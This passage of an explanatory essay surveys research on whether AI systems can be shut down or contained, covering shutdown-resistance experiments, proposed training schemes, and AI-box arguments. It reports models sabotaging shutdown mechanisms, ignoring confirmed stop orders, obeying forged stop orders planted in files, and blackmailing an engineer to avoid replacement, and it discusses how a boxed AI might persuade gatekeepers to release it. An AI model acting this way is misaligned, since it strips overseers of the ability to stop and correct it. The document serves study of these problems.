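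Sven Neth, in *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), questioned whether a robot that is uncertain about what people prefer will defer to them. He argued that a robot may not value learning, and that even one that does may not be certain to learn what people actually prefer by deferring to them. Thorstad's argument that a shutdown request should worry a sensible agent draws on the off-switch game, so it is open to these objections too.

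Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit, which is that in their game the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. Suppose the robot could disable its switch and then find out by other means whether the plan was good, and that finding out reduced the payoff by 1. This would be worth 6 − 1 = 5, whereas waiting for her is worth only 4 if she errs 20 per cent of the time. The robot would therefore disable the switch for her benefit.

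Later versions of the game let the human and the robot see different things. Suppose the robot has evidence that makes it 99 per cent sure of its plan but cannot show it to the human in time. From what she can see, the plan has only a 40 per cent chance of being good, so she would rightly stop it. Waiting is worth 0 to the robot and acting is worth 9.8, so it bypasses her, even though both want the same outcome and neither has reasoned badly. A system that knows far more than its operators would often be in this position.

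The off-switch game is a mathematical model, and it is also missing from Cullen and colleagues' list of designs with experimental support. To apply it to a language model, developers would need a way to give the model the right degree of uncertainty about what people want, and to make that uncertainty govern its actions.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

POST-agency instead drops Thornley's assumption that an agent always either prefers one of two outcomes or values them equally. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens in one run up to shutdown. A POST-agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. An agent counts as preferring one option to another if it reliably picks it, and as having no preference if it picks between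 them at random.

A POST-agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, and improving one run doesn't create a preference, as it would if the agent valued the two equally. No bonus can therefore lead it to choose one length over another.

Outside simple games, an agent can rarely choose how long it runs, but it can often change the probability of each run length. Thornley proved that a POST-agent that meets some further conditions is neutral, which roughly means that it never accepts worse results in order to shift probability between run lengths. *Towards shutdownable agents*, an October 2026 update of the paper by Cullen and colleagues, illustrates this with an AI assigned to summarise a legal case. The AI has a 65 per cent chance of being shut down early, with a summary that scores 3, and a 35 per cent chance of being shut down late, with a summary that scores 9. It could spend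 time on a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent, but both scores would then fall by 2. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises its expected score would write it. A neutral agent would not, because the summary would be worse at either shutdown time.

To train such agents, the researchers use a reward called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent goes through the same situation many times without remembering which lengths it chose before. In run number *i*, it earns

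reward = λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *c* is the value of the coins the agent collects, and *m* is the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. The number of available lengths is *k*, and *a* is the number of times it has already chosen this length. The researchers set the constant λ, which lies between 0 and 1, to 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long run both times before. In its third run, a perfect long run earns 0.9 and a perfect short one about 1.11. After 31 long runs in a row, another would earn only about 0.2. The agent cannot remember its choices, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can in that run.

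*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first showed that simple agents could learn this behaviour in gridworlds, small grids of squares that an agent moves around. Cullen and colleagues tried it with neural networks. Their agents collected coins in gridworlds of up to five squares by five, each with a fixed time until shutdown and a button that delayed it. The researchers trained the agents on 976 gridworlds and ran the final test on 200 based on designs the agents had never seen.

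The researchers measured neutrality by how random the agent's choice between run lengths was, with an even split between two lengths scoring 1. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0, while the DReST agents scored about 0.75 with one learning algorithm and 0.77 with another. An agent that chose one length 79 per cent of the time would score about 0.75, so training made the choice random but far from even. The researchers measured usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length of its run. On the test set, the DReST agents were 11 per cent more useful than ordinary agents with one algorithm and 17 per cent more useful with the other, although the ordinary agents did better on the training gridworlds. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising their training.

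### Tests of POST-agency on language models

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported near-perfect neutrality for a language model. The researchers later found that the order of the options explained part of their language-model results. For the October update, they randomised the order, let the models reason before answering, and trained four larger models on 2,048 questions about when to shut down and how much effort to put into a task.

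On unfamiliar tasks, the models with this training scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality between lengths, while the same models trained with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06. The models with this training still chose the better piece of work for a given length almost every time.

Questions like the one about the legal case are a harder test, because training included only choices whose outcomes were certain. The table shows the percentage of answers in which a model paid to make a later shutdown more likely. In the small-gain test, paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

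| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small-gain test, ordinary reward | Small-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

The training moved every model closer to neutrality, but a fully neutral agent would score 0 in every column. On the main test, all four still paid to influence their shutdown in at least about two thirds of their answers. Some of the improvement could have come from more random answers, since a model that answers at random will pay half the time. But randomness alone cannot push a rate below 50 per cent, and Qwen's rate fell below that, as did Granite's, barely. The trained models also almost always declined to pay when paying would have lowered their expected score as well.

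These were multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns. The researchers plan to test agents that operate computers. Those agents would have to find their own way to avoid shutdown instead of picking one from a list.

Even a perfectly neutral agent might resist shutdown, because neutrality rules out only resistance that makes the agent's work worse. A neutral agent would take an action that delayed shutdown if the action also improved its work no matter when shutdown came. When questions offered such an action, the trained models chose it in 95 to 100 per cent of their answers. An agent that took over extra computers to do its job better could therefore become harder to switch off as a side effect. If delaying shutdown would make the work neither better nor worse, neutrality does not determine whether the agent delays it.

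Supporters of POST see it as a failsafe because an agent with bad goals would still not resist shutdown if it were neutral. This helps only if neutrality is easier to instil than good goals. Thornley expects it to be, because the rule is simple and trainers can see exactly how long a run lasted, which lets them reward the right behaviour accurately. The researchers have not yet tested this by comparing how well POST and other conditions carry over to new situations.

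### The safety tax

POST-agency makes an agent ignore the difference between short and long runs, which often matters. Thorstad argues that it therefore imposes a high safety tax, the performance given up to make a system safer. He imagines a gridworld with two coins, where a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects both coins in five steps. A POST-agent picks at random between a two-step run and a five-step run, so it often stops before collecting both coins. Both agents get the top score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare each run only with the best run of the same length.

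Suppose each coin is worth 1, and a short run yields one coin while a long run yields two. The ordinary agent earns 2, and a POST-agent that chooses each length half the time earns 1.5 on average. If the long run yielded coins worth 100, the ordinary agent would earn 100 and the POST-agent would average 50.5. As Thorstad says, the loss in coins has no upper limit, but with two lengths and an even split it never exceeds half of what the ordinary agent earns. With ten lengths, it could reach nine tenths.

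Thorstad compares the agent to a man who refuses to pay his taxes. The man reasons that he will be better off keeping the money whether or not he goes to jail. He overlooks that paying makes jail less likely, just as the POST-agent overlooks that pressing the button gives it more time.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. But in Thorstad's example, the agent fully controls how long it runs. In most real work, every option leaves some chance of both an early shutdown and a late one. According to Thornley's theory, the agent then does the best work it can, as if it could not affect the odds of shutdown, rather than choosing at random whether to quit.

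This reduces the loss of usefulness but does not eliminate it. A neutral robot with a failing battery would not stop to recharge if the interruption made its work worse for every possible length of time before shutdown, so its owner would have to charge it. The researchers have left tests of ordinary usefulness to future work, so the size of the loss in practice is unknown. Thorstad argues more broadly that the loss is worth accepting only if dangerous resistance is likely, which he thinks nobody has shown.

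### An AI whose goal is to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose deliberately building an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down, an outcome Soares and colleagues saw as a failure. Developers would put obstacles in the agent's way and offer to remove them in return for useful work.

The obstacles would also act as a tripwire. Developers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a digital safe that only a skilled hacker could open. The AI would have to earn access by completing tasks, but if it became skilled enough at hacking, it would open the safe and switch itself off instead of using that skill against people.

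Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing, and that an AI is less likely to pursue it to extremes. An AI with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it has a reason to use more and more resources making and counting them. An AI with the goal of shutting down cannot do anything further once it has shut down.

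*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an AI whose main goal is to press a shutdown button and whose secondary goal is to be helpful. The AI runs in a weak sandbox, or closed-off computing environment, inside a second sandbox that is as strong as its builders can make it. The button is just outside the inner sandbox, which is weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI get out and press it. To guard against unrestricted web access, for example, developers could set up a public website that shuts the AI down after a single visit, and tell the AI about it. Conitzer suggests that an AI able to manipulate people dangerously could also persuade someone to visit the site.

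An AI that wants to be shut down might do terrible things to achieve it. Conitzer mentions that it might blow up the world, or release other powerful AI systems before shutting down to make sure the shutdown succeeds. Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that regards all its copies as itself and might try to destroy the world to be sure of ending them. Such an AI would have a reason to do this, because anyone who has the weights can start another copy. Training could also instil a slightly different goal from the intended one. An AI that came to care about pressing the shutdown button, and not about shutting down, might disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

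Goldstein and Robinson respond to the worry that an AI would disempower humanity before trying to shut down. They argue that people might block an attempt to take power, so the AI would do better to just try the button. People who noticed the attempt could also let the AI shut down at once. This reply is convincing when the AI can easily reach the button, but weaker when people deliberately keep the AI from it, as the design requires. An AI kept from its button would have a reason to make threats if it learned that threats led people to shut it down.

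Goldstein and Robinson concede that their design, shutdown-seeking AI, does little about an AI that behaves well in the laboratory in order to get out, or about one whose desires later change. Conitzer adds that people might come to depend on a system that eventually manages to shut itself down, and that an AI might neglect its work to look for a way to do so. He thinks this could happen if someone gave the design's instructions directly to one of today's language models, though he expects developers could solve the problem. He reports no experiment, and Cullen and colleagues do not count shutdown-seeking AI among the designs with experimental support.

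Conitzer also sketches a proof that developers using his method would never create a dangerous AI. The proof needs four strong assumptions for every dangerous level of ability.

1. Some lower level of ability is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test a system between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That system immediately escapes and presses the button.
4. Developers then stop building stronger systems.

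The second assumption fails if abilities jump too far from one model to the next, and the third depends on training having instilled the right goal. The fourth depends on developers, who might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and switching the system back on to get their work done. Conitzer thinks if they kept doing this, something would probably go wrong eventually.

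## What experiments on shutdown have found

Most shutdown experiments, unlike the POST experiments, test models as companies release them, without special training, to see what they do when a shutdown would interfere with their goals. The early ones were questionnaires. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and that more training on human feedback increased models' stated preference for avoiding shutdown. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent, and by 2025 researchers were giving models the chance to act.

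### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, released the best-known of these experiments in 2025 and published it in a journal in 2026. They asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model was told in a message that its next use of the command would shut it down. Thorstad explains that a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The study included more than 100,000 trials, according to *Existential Indifference* (2026).

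The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think that the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He is more struck by the effect of changing the instructions. A line in the user's message telling the models to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the message made clear that this applied even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the message put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

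Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives different figures from Thorstad's for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter wording. The two probably describe different versions of the test. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, but Palisade also tried putting them in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message. If placement explains the difference, the result is awkward for developers, because the system prompt is the natural place for a permanent rule about shutdown.

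### Google DeepMind's follow-up

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which tries to explain why models behave as they do, built a similar test and described it in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The team scored more strictly than Palisade, counting a model as compliant only if its next action was to run the command that would shut it down. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 1,000 attempts at each version of the test.

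| Version of the test | Complied at once (%) |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7 |
| An advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84 |
| A clear statement that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100 |
| The same, plus a warning that the model itself would be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100 |
| The original instructions, with the shutdown request only after the task was finished | 100 |

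The team also ran the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, about 500 times each, and both models complied every time. In the first row, many of the attempts outside Gemini's 7 per cent were harmless failures, such as trying to hand in the answers early, rather than sabotage of the shutdown.

Gemini's written reasoning often included speculation that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. This happened in 33 per cent of its failures in the first version and 89 per cent of the much rarer failures in the second. Readers of the post disagreed about how far this excuses the failures. One compared the second version to a maths quiz where the teacher says that if anyone tries to take your pen, you should let them, and hiding the pen would be an odd response. One of the researchers preferred to compare it to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early,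 and the player naturally assumes that getting round this is the real puzzle.

The researchers did not claim that their wording would work in general, and thought resistance could well return in a modified test. Their third version also changed two things. Gemini had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing, which counted as a failure, so part of the improvement came from telling it what to do. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well in the team's own test. Zero failures in 1,000 attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

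### A model facing replacement

Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4 put much more pressure on the model. According to Notebookcheck's *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail*, evaluators cast the model as an office assistant, which learned from fictional emails that it would be replaced and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs, far more often than earlier versions. Thorstad describes a similar scenario, in which a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 pm and the model threatened to reveal his affair unless he cancelled.

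The 84 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model. Quartz quotes Anthropic's admission that every version it tested "can be made to act inappropriately in service of goals related to self-preservation". The evaluators wrote a story that left the model few options, and 84 per cent is how often it resorted to blackmail in that story, not an estimate of how often it would do so in ordinary use. Thorstad notes that both Anthropic's researchers and Schlatter's team acknowledge that such tests are highly limited.

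### Tests on models from 2026

All of these models date from 2025, and companies have since replaced them. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, report the broadest test of newer models in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They took records of AI agents doing programming work, cut each one off partway through, inserted an order to stop, and asked a model to continue. The order took six forms, ranging from "Stop now, please" to a notice that the token budget (the amount of text allowed for the job) was nearly used up. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its real operator. They tested seven models, giving each one 9,000 such orders.

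Most of the seven models nearly always stopped when ordered to. Across all seven, they failed to stop after 0.8 per cent of orders on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a second set, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' sessions. The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check. In a third test, they hid a forged stop order in a file or query result that the agent read during its work, and the agent was supposed to keep working. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

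| Model | Did not stop, signature check available (%) | Did not stop, no check available (%) | Obeyed a forged order (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

Some disobedience therefore reflects caution about forged orders. Qwen never obeyed a forged order, but it also ignored almost half of the real ones when it had no way to tell them apart. Gemini was easy to stop, both for its operator and for anyone who could insert a line of text into a file. Saboteurs could easily exploit a system that stopped for everybody, so its owner would soon want it to be harder to stop.

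Caution does not explain everything. In the developers' sessions, 60.8 per cent of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the order was real. Kimi once confirmed an order and then postponed the shutdown because its finished work was "unsubmitted". In the runs without a signature check, the agent carried on working without refusing in 77 per cent of failures, so an operator who watched only for explicit refusals would have missed most of them.

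Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety organisation, came closer to repeating Palisade's experiment. In October 2026 it gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a series of maths tasks and warned it that the next task would trigger a shutdown. The model disabled the shutdown in 39 per cent of trials when it had only the warning, and in 2.56 per cent when it was clearly told to allow the shutdown, according to *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Fangcun AI stressed that this does not show a conscious attempt to avoid shutdown, and found that the model was better than DeepSeek's earlier ones at obeying such explicit instructions.

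The companies' own reports add limited evidence on shutdown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, each of which an AI investigator probed in about 4,100 sessions. The summary rates Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 on misaligned behaviour overall, but gives no separate figure for shutdown. Anthropic lists very long tasks and work alongside other agents among the audit's possible blind spots. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

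It is hard to tell whether resistance has risen or fallen since 2025. Fangcun AI's comparison suggests a fall for one company's models. The results for Grok 4 and Grok 4.6 cannot be compared directly, because they come from different tests. Palisade gave models an opportunity to defeat a shutdown mechanism, and Grok 4 resisted in about 70 per cent of trials even after an instruction to allow shutdown. Biyani and colleagues asked models to obey an order, and Grok 4.6 ignored at most 0.4 per cent of verifiable orders. None of these 2026 studies puts the successors of o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 through Palisade's test, so the trend for those models is unmeasured.

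### Three explanations for resistance

A model might resist shutdown because it is trying to finish its task, because it misreads its instructions, or because it has something like a drive to survive, which would make it avoid shutdown whatever the task. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering* asked a small model to choose between KEEP and STOP. It does not treat a choice of KEEP as proof of a self-preservation motive, because any of these explanations could account for that choice. However, the explanations predict different results when experimenters change the test.

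| Change to the test | Trying to finish the task | Misreading instructions | Drive to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already finished | Resistance stops | Resistance mostly stops | Resistance continues |
| A clear order puts shutdown first | Resistance may continue | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue |
| The shutdown becomes permanent | Little change | Little change | Resistance rises |
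| A different system faces the shutdown, and the task does not need it | No resistance | Little resistance | Little or no resistance |

Google DeepMind made the first three changes and saw no resistance. This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in those models, but the tests could have missed a weak one. In every version where the team raised the stakes or waited for the task to end, the model also had an order to shut down, and its tendency to follow orders may have outweighed a mild preference for staying on. A better test would let a model with no work left learn of a permanent shutdown without being told to cooperate.

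Biyani and colleagues' results fit the first explanation better than the second. In 12 to 26 per cent of failures, depending on the source of the tasks, the models' stated reason was that the task took priority. Some failures did involve misreading, as when Kimi took the token-budget warning as a cue to finish quickly. However, the models gave no reason in about half of the failures on the first set of programming tasks. Stated reasons may also become less informative, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among its best models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

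The blackmail result is the hardest to explain as an attempt to finish a task. One reader of Google DeepMind's post pointed out that models in Anthropic's research seemed to resist even without a specific goal. But the scenario was fictional, with a secret, a villain and a deadline, and a model that has learned from many stories may have been continuing this one. A role-swap test by Migliarini and colleagues (2026) avoids such a dramatic plot. *Existential Indifference* describes it as asking a model to decide whether new software should replace old software, with the model cast as the old software in one version and the new software in the other. If the model invents drawbacks to switching only when it is the old software, it is biased towards itself. Neither an unfinished task nor unclear instructions would produce that pattern.

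The Bulgarian news article *ИИ иска право на самозащита* reports on an experiment from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford in which agents told to shut down another AI system tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases. Some spoke of a right to self-defence. A drive to survive would not easily explain this, because the agents' own survival was not at stake. Perhaps the models had absorbed human attitudes to killing and applied them to software, which would be a fourth explanation.

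Some people cite evolution as a reason to expect AI systems to have a survival drive. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has called survival the most basic goal of any agent. The psychologist Peter J. Marshall, in an article covered in Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, objects that natural selection favoured rabbits that ran from foxes without instructing any rabbit to stay alive. He considers it an open question why some resistance persisted in Palisade's study after clear instructions.

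### From resistance in tests to extinction

Thorstad sets out how people argue from such experiments to an existential risk.

1. Some leading AI systems today resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will therefore probably do so too.
3. Without substantial intervention, some of them will therefore probably resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

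He expects little dispute about the first two steps and gives four objections to relying on Palisade's study for the third. The models in that study had no opportunity to do significant harm. It was also a single study of a single task. Once the models had instructions to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, one of the thirteen models. Google DeepMind removed the resistance in three leading models by making the instructions even clearer.

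Later experiments weaken some of these objections. Several studies with different designs have now found failures to stop, and in Biyani and colleagues' tests the worst performers were Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, while Grok was among the best. Clear instructions don't always work either, since some models carried on after confirming a plain order to stop. Thorstad's point about harm still stands, because a model that finishes a bug fix against orders gives little evidence of whether it would defy someone trying to prevent a massacre. Anthropic's test did involve harm to a person, but blackmailing a fictional supervisor is far less severe than killing everyone.

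Thorstad also expects a model to respond better to a serious request backed by reasons, but the evidence is mixed. In the runs without a signature check, models ignored an emergency halt from a human overseer in 0.9 per cent of cases on one set of tasks and 3.1 per cent on the other. They ignored the token-budget warning in 20.6 and 31.1 per cent of cases. However, when the order gave a detailed reason, a production failure that needed the agent's computing resources, the models that did not stop usually questioned whether the order was genuine.

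Some people reply that these results are worrying precisely because the tests were so mild. They argue that a model that will work around a shutdown to finish a few maths problems has already followed the logic of instrumental convergence, and that a more capable model with more at stake could follow it further. One reader of Google DeepMind's post argued that clear instructions only outweigh this reasoning for now rather than remove it, and that nobody can write an instruction in advance against every harmful act that might help with a task.

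One of the researchers answered that the source of the goal matters a great deal. A model that gets its goal from its instructions can also follow an instruction to put shutdown first. He called such a model "a powerful and dangerous tool", but was much more afraid of one with long-term goals of its own that no prompt could override. The reader thought the danger would be about the same either way, because nearly any goal a person typed in would give the model the same reason to stay on. The experiments cannot settle this disagreement, since they mostly test goals given in the prompt. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest repeating their test on models deliberately trained to have bad goals.

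Even a low rate of failure matters if there are many copies. Suppose each copy of a model fails to stop 0.3 per cent of the time, and an operator orders 1,000 copies to stop. If the failures are independent, about three copies will keep running, and the chance that at least one does is 95 per cent. A company with a misbehaving coding agent can repeat the order or cut the power, so for it this is a nuisance. It becomes dangerous if the remaining copies can keep the operator from shutting them down.

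Biyani and colleagues also point out that their test begins when the order to stop arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would count as fully compliant.

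## Whether an AI can be kept disconnected from the world

An agent can manipulate its operators only if it can reach them. Premise 2 is that people can control what a system reaches, and so keep it from acting beyond the machines it runs on. Writers on AI safety call this boxing. The box has to be in place before anything goes wrong, because cutting connections is harder after a system has copied itself elsewhere.

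### What isolation restricts

A proposal to isolate an AI may involve any of the following restrictions.

| What people restrict | How they might do it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | An air gap, meaning no cable or radio link to other computers | Files that people carry across on a disk |
| Physical machines | No robots or laboratory equipment, and a metal enclosure (a Faraday cage) that blocks radio signals | Whatever people build on the AI's advice |
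| Information going in | Withholding facts about the AI's hardware, its guards or the outside world | Facts the AI can infer from everything else it knows |
| Answers coming out | Short answers in a fixed format, for a few readers | The effect of the answers on those readers |

Engineers can cut a cable and verify the cut, but information is harder to control. A language model trained on a large share of the internet has already been exposed to a great deal of information about people and computers, probably including proposals for boxing AI. A system with all these restrictions fully applied would pose very little danger, but nobody would have a reason to build it.

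### An AI that only answers questions

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a compromise called an oracle AI, which they define as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

The main difficulty is that a disconnected AI still influences the world when people act on its answers. Suppose a government asks an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a vaccine and receives a genetic sequence. Chemists make the vaccine and nurses inject it into millions of people. If the chemists could not follow the reasoning behind the sequence, they have carried out a plan they did not understand. The government could avoid this risk by never acting on the oracle's answers, but then the oracle would be useless.

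Some of an oracle's answers are easy to check. Anyone can test a proposed factorisation of a large number by multiplying the factors, and a short program can check each step of a formal proof. But people may have to try a drug or an economic policy to find out what it does, and a hostile system could choose one whose harm appears late. So an oracle is safest in mathematics and much less safe in medicine or government.

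Limiting the length of an oracle's answers also makes it safer, but less useful. A yes or no carries one bit of information, so 20 answers can pick out one message from about a million. A gene 1,000 letters long holds up to 2,000 bits, since each letter is one of four, and an oracle allowed one yes or no a day would need more than five years to transmit it. The limit makes it hard to smuggle out a detailed plan, but it hinders delivering a cure just as much. Even a single yes or no can do great harm if the question is whether an incoming missile is real.

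Another problem is that forecasts can cause the events they predict. If training has rewarded an oracle for accuracy and somebody asks whether a bank will fail, "yes" may be more likely to prove correct, because depositors who believe it will withdraw their money and make the bank fail.

Anyone with access to an oracle can also turn it into an agent by running the commands it suggests and reporting the results back.

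### The AI-box role-plays

Even a system that can only talk might persuade somebody to connect it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, tested this idea in two role-plays with people who said that nothing could persuade them. He played the AI in a private text chat lasting at least two hours, and the other person played a gatekeeper who alone could let it out. Both gatekeepers let him out, even though Yudkowsky had offered to pay them if they didn't, $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

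Afterwards Yudkowsky wrote down rules for future games. The person playing the AI may not offer real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released does not count. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and even drop out of character, but has to keep talking. If the gatekeeper tests a cancer cure that the AI has offered, the AI player decides the result. Neither player may reveal what was said unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that sceptics could not read the conversation and say that it would never have worked on them.

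In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he reports three more games, with thousands of dollars at stake. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose. Volunteers have since played without him. One described the experience in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports on one game in each role, finds the rules lacking and proposes changes.

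The games are evidence against the strong claim that no typed conversation could change the mind of a person who had resolved to refuse. They support little beyond that, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five games are compatible with an underlying success rate from about 15 to 95 per cent. That range assumes a random sample of gatekeepers, but Yudkowsky picked his first opponents because they believed in boxing, and the later ones approached him and offered money.

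Because the conversations are secret, nobody can tell whether the winning arguments would work on a guard at a real facility or worked only because it was a game. A real gatekeeper would have far more reason to refuse, but a real superintelligence would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky, might have months instead of hours, and could offer real rewards. The games don't test the effect of any of these differences. The rules also exclude the obvious defence of requiring several people to agree before anyone opens the box, though Yudkowsky listed that as a variant for others to try.

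### The undecidability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) use mathematics to argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (published in a journal in 2021) that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They define containment more strictly than usual, as having a control strategy that stops the machine from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise.

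Alfonseca and colleagues base their argument about harm on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will finish or run forever on a given input. Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can do this for every program and every input.

1. Suppose somebody has a harm checker, which takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
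2. Choose any program T. Write a new program that first runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. Running T harms nobody, because T is cut off from the outside world. The new program therefore harms people if T finishes, and otherwise does not.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program thus reveals whether T finishes.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every T, which Turing proved impossible. So the harm checker cannot exist.

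For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that no such number exists. To decide whether the new program was dangerous, the checker would have to decide whether the conjecture was true.

In the last step, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, with the state of the whole world as its input. A control strategy would then need the impossible checker, so they conclude that nobody can compute how to contain such a machine.

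The proof is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than the paper's title. It rules out any single method that gives the right answer about every program, while leaving reliable answers about many particular programs possible. The paper's own example is the busy beaver, a very simple computing machine that writes the most symbols before stopping of any machine with the same number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved, and that nobody knew whether any could beat the record of 4,098 symbols. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that none could.

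A checker could also block every program that it cannot prove safe. It would never let a harmful program through, but it would stop many harmless ones. This does not count as containment under the definition above, which requires the strategy to let harmless programs run. Someone trying to prevent extinction might still accept the loss of those harmless programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They object that formal verification, in which researchers prove that a program has a desired property, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. A machine that helped with epidemics or climate change would need the wider world as its input. This is a strong practical reason to doubt that anyone could verify a superintelligence, but it would be just as strong without the theorem. The theorem applies equally to ordinary software.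 Alfonseca and colleagues say that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence.

Isolating an AI does not require predicting what it will do, just as a zoo can keep a tiger without knowing where it will walk next. In *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) argue that the proof does not apply to safety measures in the environment where the AI runs, because it assumes that safety has to come from the AI's own code and from predicting its behaviour. They think superintelligence is probably uncontrollable unless people can kill it, and they want security hardware that is physically separate from the main processor to make that possible.

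The proof itself depends on isolation at step 3, where an arbitrary program is harmless because it is cut off from the world. Alfonseca and colleagues do not deny that people could seal an AI in a Faraday cage, but they object that doing so would sacrifice the enormous benefits of having an AI. Once people let its answers out to get some of those benefits, they have to judge which answers are safe to act on, which brings back the problem of prediction.

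### Limits that apply to any intelligence

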